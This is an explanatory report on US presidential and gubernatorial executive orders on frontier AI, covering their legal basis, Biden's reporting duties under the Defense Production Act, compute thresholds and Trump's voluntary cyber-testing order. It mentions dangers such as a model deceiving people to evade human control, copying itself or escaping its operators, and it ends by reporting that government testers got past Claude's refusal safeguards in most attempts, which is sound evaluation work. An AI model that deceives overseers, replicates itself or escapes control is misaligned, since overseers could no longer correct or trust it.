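# Executive orders on frontier AI in the United States: what presidents and governors have ordered and what such orders can do

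## What an executive order is and where it gets its force

An executive order is a written, published directive from a president or a governor to the officials who work under them. American presidents have issued such orders since George Washington, mostly to run the executive branch, the part of government that carries out the laws. In recent years presidents and governors have also issued them on artificial intelligence (AI). Some are meant to provide oversight of the most capable models, others to hold back state AI laws, and a few to prepare for job losses from AI.

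A president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress. Cabinet secretaries must follow it because they work for the president, but it can impose a duty on an AI company only where the Constitution or a statute already gives the president the power to do so. The legal force of each instruction in an order therefore depends on which power, if any, supports it.

### Orders, statutes, regulations and posts

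Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of an executive order, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue one. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) guide, nevertheless treats the power as settled. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* traces it to historical practice, the executive's own interpretations and court decisions. George Washington used the power to ask his department heads for "a clear account" of their affairs. Later presidents used executive orders to desegregate the armed forces, intern Japanese Americans and have agencies review their customer service.

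President Kennedy set the usual procedure in 1962. A draft goes to the White House budget office, then to the Justice Department, which checks its form and legality, then to the Office of the Federal Register, which checks for clerical errors, and then back to the president. A president faces no penalty for skipping these steps, and Richards notes that some important orders have skipped them.

An executive order usually opens with a phrase such as "by the authority vested in me as President", which the American Bar Association's *What Is an Executive Order* lists among the standard parts. This opening is a good place to start looking for the order's legal authority. President Biden's sanctions order of February 2021 named the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and several other statutes there. The opening of Executive Order 14409, President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary model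 testing, refers only to "the Constitution and the laws" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). But a president can also invoke a statute later in the text, as Biden did in his order on AI with the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense.

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can bind companies and private citizens directly, and it stays in force until a later statute changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency regulation can also bind companies, but only within the limits a statute sets for the agency. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires the agency to publish a proposal and take comments before it adopts a rule. A president can order an agency to start writing a regulation, but the order can't expand what the statute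 allows the regulation to contain.

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that courts cannot review a president's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act. People who object to an order therefore often sue the officials who carry it out, whose actions courts can review.

A presidential memorandum is hard to tell apart from an executive order. More than twenty types of presidential directive exist, according to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*, and the most common besides executive orders are memoranda and proclamations. Richards finds no clear difference in substance between them. Each has legal effect only if it rests on one of the president's powers. The label matters mainly for publication. Executive orders and proclamations must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, unless they lack general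 legal effect or apply only to federal agencies and their staff. A president may be able to avoid that rule by calling the document something else. Statutes also occasionally require the president to use a particular form.

Public statements have no legal force of their own. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that in the autumn of 2026 Trump labeled anyone who still used the term "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy", but this created no legal duty for anyone. Judges do sometimes use a president's statements about an order as evidence of what it means.

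### Article II and delegated authority

Presidential power comes from the Constitution and from acts of Congress. Article II of the Constitution vests the president with "the executive Power", makes the president commander in chief and requires the president to see that the laws are carried out. Truman relied on his position as commander in chief when he desegregated the armed forces in 1948, sixteen years before Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. Everyday supervision of the executive branch also rests on Article II. The president's constitutional powers are strongest in military and foreign affairs, but they have limits there too. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice had no legal effect, because it had no basis in the Constitution or in any act of Congress.

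The other source is delegated authority, which is power that a legislature gives the executive by statute. Richards observes that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. In the Defense Production Act, for example, Congress authorized the president to require companies to put defense contracts first and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump issued an order finding that meat and poultry met the act's criteria. He passed his powers over those supplies to the secretary of agriculture, who could then use them on private meat processors. The processors' obligation to comply came from the act, which the order invoked.

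The same statute limits what the president may do. Before using the act to control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met. An order that ignored those conditions would exceed the authority Congress delegated.

Some delegations are far looser. The immigration statute in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) lets the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" for as long as the president thinks necessary. The Supreme Court upheld Trump's travel restrictions largely on that wording. Richards cautions that courts deferred more to the president there because the case involved national security and foreign affairs, and that a purely domestic order might get less deference. AI is both a domestic and a national security matter, because the same model can be a consumer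 product and a tool for breaking into foreign computer networks.

Congress can also supply the authority for an order after it is issued, though a president can't count on that. President Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska by order in 1923, and it was unclear whether any statute let him include land under water. Decades later, the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified his order in the law that made Alaska a state.

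### The steel seizure and Justice Jackson's three categories

The leading case on the limits of executive orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). When a strike threatened steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued and won. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes but had chosen other methods.

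Courts today rely less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence of Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but gave separate reasons. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about the subject:

1. Congress has authorized the action, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate. Courts start from a strong presumption that the action is valid.
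2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which both branches may have some authority. Long silence from Congress can help the president here. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915) the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to reserve public land, partly because presidents had made at least 252 such orders before 1910 and Congress had never objected.
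3. Congress has opposed the action, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb". Only the president's own constitutional powers remain, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

Jackson then applied this to the mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had already addressed the subject by creating three procedures for taking over property, none of which Truman had used. The president's power was therefore at its lowest ebb. The seizure could stand only if steel mills lay within the president's domain and beyond the control of Congress, which they did not.

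Jackson called his own scheme "somewhat over-simplified", and in 1981 the Supreme Court described a spectrum running from explicit authorization by Congress to explicit prohibition. Most of the argument in a real case is about where the order falls on that spectrum. In *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered an order to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The Constitution gives spending power to Congress, and Congress had not let the president add this condition. The court found the president's power at its "lowest ebb" and held the order unconstitutional. An order requiring AI companies to submit their models for government approval would raise the same question of whether Congress had authorized the requirement, not addressed it, or chosen another method.

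Congress can't authorize a president to do something the Constitution forbids. In 1996 Congress gave the president the power to cancel individual items in spending laws, and two years later the Supreme Court struck it down. An order must also respect individual rights, including freedom of speech.

### The clauses at the end

Presidential orders usually end with a section of "general provisions" in nearly identical words. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the federal chapter on AI policy, reproduces them in the notes after the statute. These provisions explain much of why orders often fall short of the goals in their opening paragraphs.

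One clause requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so if the order conflicts with a statute, they must follow the statute. The clause also lets government lawyers argue, when somebody sues, that an order limited to lawful acts can't be unlawful. But in the San Francisco case, the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument for an order whose specific commands were unlawful.

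The same sentence normally makes the order "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress decides how the government spends money, and this clause keeps agencies from reading an order as permission to spend what Congress has not provided. A president may order an agency to test AI models, but the order does not provide money for the engineers or computers needed to do it.

Under a final clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If a president gives an agency ninety days to publish a safety standard and the agency misses the deadline, a citizen or company can't sue on the basis of the order. Only the president and the agency's superiors can enforce it, and they may no longer want to. The clause does not stop someone harmed by the order from suing on the ground that the order, or an agency's action under it, is illegal.

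### How orders end

An order stays in force when the president who signed it leaves office. It ends when a president revokes it, when Congress overrides it or when a court strikes it down.

Revocation is by far the easiest, because it takes only a new order and the president need not consult anyone. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order in which President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden signed his order on AI on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

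Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have already done under it. A regulation, for instance, normally stays in effect until the agency completes the steps needed to withdraw it. Three days after rescinding Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the rescinded order.

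Congress can change or cancel an order that rests on authority it delegated to the president (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*), but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on a power belonging to the president alone. The president can veto a bill that cancels an order, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. Courts can also act against an order, but only when someone with a concrete injury sues.

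### Governors

A governor's position is broadly similar. A governor can direct state agencies but needs a source of legal power to do anything more, and can revoke a predecessor's orders. Only one federal statute comes close to defining an executive order. It is part of a compact on sharing criminal records, and it covers orders by both presidents and state chief executives.

A governor's power, though, comes from the state's constitution and statutes, so the same order might be valid in one state and void in another. Some governors also have less control over the executive branch than a president has. In California, for example, voters elect the attorney general and several other senior officials, and the governor cannot dismiss them at will. But state emergency laws can give a governor broad temporary powers over private conduct, as when governors closed businesses in 2020. A governor must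 also stay within federal law, which overrides conflicting state law.

### Two orders about a name

In September 2026, Trump and Governor Gavin Newsom of California each signed an order about what to call AI. Neither needed the cooperation of anyone outside his own administration.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Trump's term covers far more, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI.

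Newsom replied a day later with order N-10-26. Under the order, California state agencies will keep using the term "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ..." (quoted in Giella).

Both orders are easy to defend in law because a chief executive may choose the words used by the offices under their control, and neither order requires anything of a private person. The orders don't conflict, since Trump directs federal agencies and Newsom directs California's.

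The orders leave the statutory definition of artificial intelligence unchanged. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code defines it as a machine-based system that works toward objectives set by people and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Congress enacted that definition, and only Congress can replace it. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name*, stresses that Trump's order does not do so. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to submit draft wording for a new definition, which Congress would then have to vote on. Existing regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Representative Ted Lieu of California has predicted that Congress will not adopt the new term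 for AI in general.

The change has been uneven even inside the federal government. Giella found in early December that officials had mostly complied, but agency websites still used "AI" alongside the new term. An Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" listed twelve projects and used "AI" in the descriptions of half of them. Since agencies have been slow to change a word, a president should expect at least as much trouble with an order that calls for new staff, technical skill or the help of companies.

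*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the governor's office, describes Newsom's order as "permanently" settling the name in California, but he or a later governor can revoke it. Newsom also signed several statutes that day. One forbids employers to rely on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss a worker, and another requires them to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. These statutes bind private businesses, and a later governor can't revoke them by executive order.

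### Frontier models, CAISI and the main orders

The legal definition of AI is broad enough to include a simple program that recommends films, but much of the debate over safety concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws and orders define these models differently, so a model can count as frontier under one text but not another. Biden's order used the amount of computing that went into training a model. Executive Order 14409 uses the term "covered frontier model" for one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service.

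The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body in the Commerce Department, does much of the testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies that develop them. A president can give it new tasks by executive order, as with any other part of the department, but whether a company must take part in the testing is a separate legal question.

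Among the main orders since October 2023 are:

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which includes reporting duties for developers of powerful models.
- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds Biden's order through Executive Order 14148.
- January 23, 2025: Executive Order 14179 calls for an AI action plan within 180 days.
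- July 2025: Trump orders the government not to use AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts it.
- December 11, 2025: Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes aim at state AI laws.
- May 21, 2026: Newsom orders California's agencies to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI.
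- June 2, 2026: Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up voluntary testing of covered frontier models.
- September 29, 2026: Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence".
- September 30, 2026: Newsom's order N-10-26 keeps "artificial intelligence" in California.

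## Requiring reports from developers: the Biden order and the Defense Production Act

Most of Biden's October 2023 order assigned studies and documents to federal agencies, but section 4.2 required private companies to give the government information about their most powerful AI models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for this requirement, so section 4.2 could require only what that statute allows the government to demand.

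### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the secretary of commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to perform them well. Examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities counted even if safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

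These companies had to report on an ongoing basis about:

- **Training:** current and planned training runs, and the physical and digital security around them.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model weights (the learned parameters, which are what a thief would need to run a copy), and how the company protected them.
- **Red-team results:** how the model performed when testers deliberately looked for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company did in response.

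The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests, and it did not let the government delay or forbid a model's release.

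Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose information about future large models.

Section 4.2 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. This part relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Earlier presidents had used that statute against foreign hackers in much the same way (Mondaq, 2023), but using the Defense Production Act to get safety information from AI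 developers was new.

### The compute thresholds

A company can't test the abilities of a model it has not yet trained, but the order covered planned models too. It therefore used the amount of computing as a stand-in, with thresholds that applied until the secretary of commerce set others:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
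| AI model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

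A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need an estimated 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations to train, which is above the general threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 4.5 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³, or about one three-hundredth of the threshold. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so a biological model the size of GPT-3, trained on as many tokens, would have exceeded it. So would a model with 10 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens of genetic data.

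Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* gives the speed of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, about 50,500 chips reach the order's threshold for computing clusters. Nvidia's figure relies on a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and without it roughly twice as many chips are needed. A cluster exactly at the threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days, at its theoretical maximum speed, though real training runs are slower.

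A company could use these thresholds to work out before training whether it had to report. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better data and methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as an older one above it, which is presumably why the order required the secretary to update the conditions regularly.

### From the order to a proposed rule

The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, but the power to require reports is in section 705. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) quotes that section, which lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Defense Production Act. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The government must keep most of the information confidential.

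Presidents leave this work to their departments. Executive Order 13603, which Obama signed in 2012, delegated powers under the Act to department heads. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that Congress could supersede that delegation by amending the statute. Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and surveys defense suppliers, was responsible for collecting AI reports.

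Some reporting was due to begin before any regulation existed. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* on January 29, 2024, that developers would start giving the government their safety test results. The bureau then sought to make the duty regular. On September 11, 2024, it published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), which would have added AI to its existing regulations on industrial surveys.

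Under the proposal, companies above the thresholds would have had to notify the bureau every quarter. Covered companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that each quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for additions in its comment on the proposal, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), including fuller reporting of red-team results, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

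The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. The bureau never issued a final rule.

### The argument that the Act allows peacetime reporting

The legal case for the reports has four premises.

1. The Act lets the government question industry. Section 705 expressly covers studies of how well the American industrial base can support the national defense, and the Commerce Department already had regulations for such surveys.
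2. "National defense" includes much that happens in peacetime. Congress defined it to cover military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. The scarcity findings that a president must make before controlling the civilian market for a material do not apply to section 705.
3. AI developers are part of the industrial base. The armed forces use AI, and section 705 applies to "any person" without listing industries.
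4. The information bears on national defense. A government that relies on AI models needs to know whether they work, whether a foreign power could steal the weights and where the computing capacity is. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued along these lines that the reports would help ensure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse.

The first two premises are close to the text of the statute, and the third is hard to deny now that the military uses commercial models. The fourth is more doubtful, and its strength depends on the item being reported. Asking a company how much computing power it has is much like asking a steelmaker how much steel it can produce. Whether a model can copy itself, or help an amateur make a pathogen, looks more like a question about a product's danger to the public. The government could answer that the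 military can't rely on a model that escapes its operators' control, and that protection against biological attack is part of homeland security. Both answers are reasonable, but a similar argument could make safety information about many products count as defense information.

### The objections and the replies

Critics of the Act complained in general terms that its use had grown too broad. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt* argued that presidents had gradually stretched the Act, that Congress should tighten its definitions, and that companies might invest less if they feared its use. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, likewise objects to an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

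Congress made some of this expansion itself. It added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of national defense in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003, and it has reauthorized provisions of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. It has also extended the Act since Biden's order without excluding AI, but this is weak evidence of approval, because by the time of the most recent extensions Trump had revoked the order and there was no active AI reporting program for Congress to object to.

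A company could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan for moving electricity generation away from coal, and it was especially suspicious of an agency that found a sweeping new power in an old statute. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, and AI has great economic and political importance.

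But the importance of an industry does not make every demand on it a major question. In the leading cases, the government tried to restructure power generation, cancel student debt or stop evictions across the country. Section 4.2 required reports from a small number of large companies, and section 705 expressly gives the president power to obtain information. The objection would be stronger if officials used the reports to pressure companies into delaying a release, since the reporting duty would then work as an informal licensing system.

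*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) weakened an argument defenders might make, that courts should relax the major questions doctrine for national security. The Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the case concerned foreign trade and a declared emergency.

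The proposed rule also came at a bad time for the government. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before the bureau published its proposal. A judge would therefore have decided independently whether section 705 covers safety tests, giving the bureau's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. However, the Court also recognized that Congress sometimes deliberately gives the executive discretion, and it cited words such as "appropriate" as a sign of this. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion". A court would still decide the limits of that discretion, but the government would have considerable freedom within them.

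The last objection comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. The Supreme Court has been lenient toward rules that make businesses disclose plain facts in advertising, as in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), but much less lenient when the required statement is controversial. A company might argue that the size of its cluster is a plain fact, but that it would be giving an opinion on a disputed subject if it had to report how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are good enough. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument from a social media company in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided the week before the bureau published its rule. It held that California probably could not make such companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

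The comparison is limited because California would have made those reports public. Reports under section 705 go to the government in confidence and do not require a company to express a view to its customers. Businesses routinely give the government confidential information, for instance in tax filings and industrial surveys, and courts rarely treat this as a free speech problem. The bureau could also have reduced the risk by asking for test results but not for a company's opinion of them.

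No court ruled on these objections before the order ended. Under the statute's text, the duties to report computing clusters and the security of model weights were probably lawful. The duty to report safety tests was more open to challenge, mainly because it was hard to describe as part of a survey of industrial capacity. If a court had found that section 705 did not cover that duty, Biden would have lost the strong presumption of validity that Justice Jackson gave to presidential actions authorized by Congress.

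### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the instruction to collect AI reports. A final regulation would have kept the reporting duty in force for a time, but the bureau had not finished one in the roughly three months since the comment period closed.

On January 23, Trump ordered a review in which officials were to suspend, revise or rescind any earlier action that conflicted with his new policy. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes that policy as reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation. A proposed rule requiring quarterly reports was unlikely to be adopted under it.

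The Act itself did not change, nor did the bureau's general regulations on industrial surveys or the delegation in Executive Order 13603. In principle, the Commerce Department could therefore survey AI developers again without a new executive order, at least about matters clearly within section 705. Some of the testing work also continued by agreement with the companies. Trump's later Executive Order 14409 gave agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service, but kept model testing voluntary.

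### Whether the powers are still in force

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. A stopgap spending law moved the latest deadline from September 30, 2026, to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026), so the powers are still in force in early December. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

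Congress has let the Defense Production Act's temporary provisions lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that are exempt from expiration, and section 705 is not among them. But section 705 itself lets the president collect information for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. A company that received a demand for information during a lapse could dispute how this two-year rule interacts with the expiration date.

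A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. That is still a trivial sum for a leading AI company, so the threat of prosecution would matter more. The bill would also create a subcommittee to advise on how emerging technology, including AI, affects the national defense. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but as of August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

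The most serious proposal to use the Act on an AI company since Biden's order came from the Pentagon and was unrelated to safety reports. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, open its technology to unrestricted military use. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that officials threatened to invoke the Act if the company refused.

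An analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, concluded that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which lets the government compel companies to accept and prioritize defense contracts. Biden had used only the power to gather information, in Title VII. The analysis called the Biden precedent double-edged for Anthropic (excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). It made it harder to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, but it did not make every demand under the Act lawful. An order to supply a model without its safeguards would need a far stronger legal basis than a request for test results.

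Some members of Congress would prefer not to rely on the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department its own statutory power to evaluate advanced models.

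## Voluntary testing and voluntary commitments

An executive order can also set up voluntary tests for companies. The president then needs power only over the officials who run the tests, and Article II already provides that power. Trump chose this approach in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. In September he moved further from formal law by signing a joint pledge with six companies.

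### The clauses of section 3

Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, sets out the testing scheme. Officials have 60 days, until August 1, to build a test of hacking ability and a framework for sharing new models with the government. Three bodies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order does not name CAISI, which is part of that institute.

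Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order lets officials choose the tasks. A test might give a model a program with a hidden flaw and check whether the model can find the flaw and write code to exploit it. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would fall outside the definition if it were poor at breaking into computers.

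The NSA's threshold is based on the dangerous ability itself, not on computing power like the thresholds in Biden's order, so it also covers a small model with unusual hacking skill. But a company can't run a classified test on its own, and nobody can score a model before it exists.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The order sets no time limit and provides no appeal. Because of the standard closing clause, a developer that disagrees can't sue on the basis of the order. The designation by itself imposes no duty, however, so the developer has less reason to sue.

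Section 3(b) requires the voluntary framework to let developers ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. Developers must also be able to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and to work with the government to choose those partners.

The access clause requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misuse by insiders. It does not specify what officials should do with the model once they have it. They need not write a report or reach a conclusion, and a developer told of problems may still release the model.

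The partner clause aims to give operators of critical infrastructure a head start, since a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. Section 2 supports this with a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Early access is also commercially valuable, but the order contains no criteria for choosing which companies get it.

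Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but the clause does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves agencies' statutory authority. So the administration did not contradict the clause when it used export controls against two Anthropic models later in June.

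The same order also includes a mandatory measure backed by statute. Section 2 tells CISA to issue "Binding Operational Directives" on cyber defense. Civilian federal agencies must follow these directives because a 2014 statute gave the Department of Homeland Security that power over them, but no equivalent statute covers AI developers.

### Why public release can come after day 30

The 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Suppose that officials need 10 days to decide whether a model qualifies, use the whole access period, and agree with the developer that partners should have the model for 45 days before everyone else. Counting from the start of government access, the schedule is:

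| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −10 | The developer asks whether its model qualifies, and officials run the benchmark |
| 0 | The NSA director designates the model, and government access begins |
| 30 | Trusted partners receive the model |
| 30 to 75 | Partners search their own systems for flaws and fix them |
| 75 | The developer releases the model to the public |

The day of public release is the sum of the two stages:

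public release = days of government access + days of partner access

In this example, officials take 30 days and partners take 45, so the public gets the model on day 75, which is 85 days after the developer first asked. Only the 30-day figure comes from the order, and it is a maximum. If officials finish in 10 days and partners need 14, the public gets the model on day 24. The order sets no minimum or maximum for the partner stage.

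Some of the access period may add no delay, because the government can test a model in the last weeks before launch, while the company runs its own safety tests and prepares the product. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless advised clients to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the period.

If a developer plans no partner stage, the order gives no event from which to count back. The sensible reading would be to count back from public release. The order also does not address changes made to the model after the government has tested it. A company that kept training the model until launch would release a version that officials had not examined.

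### From the May draft to the signed order

The White House shelved an earlier draft in May. It provided for 90 days of government access and gave the Commerce Department no role. The signed order cut the period to 30 days and added Commerce as a department to be consulted.

If the 90 days had run up to partner release, as the 30 days do, the public release in the example would have fallen on day 135. Developers can lose their lead over a competitor in that time, and few will volunteer for a scheme that makes them lose it. But a month leaves testers little time to investigate a surprising result. At Commerce, CAISI's staff already knew how to test commercial models and had relationships with developers, so a scheme run entirely by security agencies could have duplicated their work.

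According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute critical of the administration, Trump's turn toward testing began in April 2026, when news came that Anthropic's new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order does not mention Mythos, but it fits this explanation well because it defines a covered frontier model entirely by hacking ability. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but also acknowledges "new national security considerations".

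Trump signed the order without a livestream or public ceremony. Unlike Biden's order, it requires nothing of developers, and it covers a much smaller range of dangers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* therefore overstates the similarity when it calls the result "a full circle, completed in 17 months".

### The earlier agreements with CAISI

The government had already been testing models by agreement for almost two years. On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, for research and testing.

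The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, a few weeks later, OpenAI's o1. They published their findings in November and December 2024. They examined how well the models could help with biological research, break into computer systems, and develop software and AI. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent, against 35 percent for the best model they compared it with. The institutes also attacked the safeguards meant to make Claude refuse dangerous requests, and in most cases got past them.

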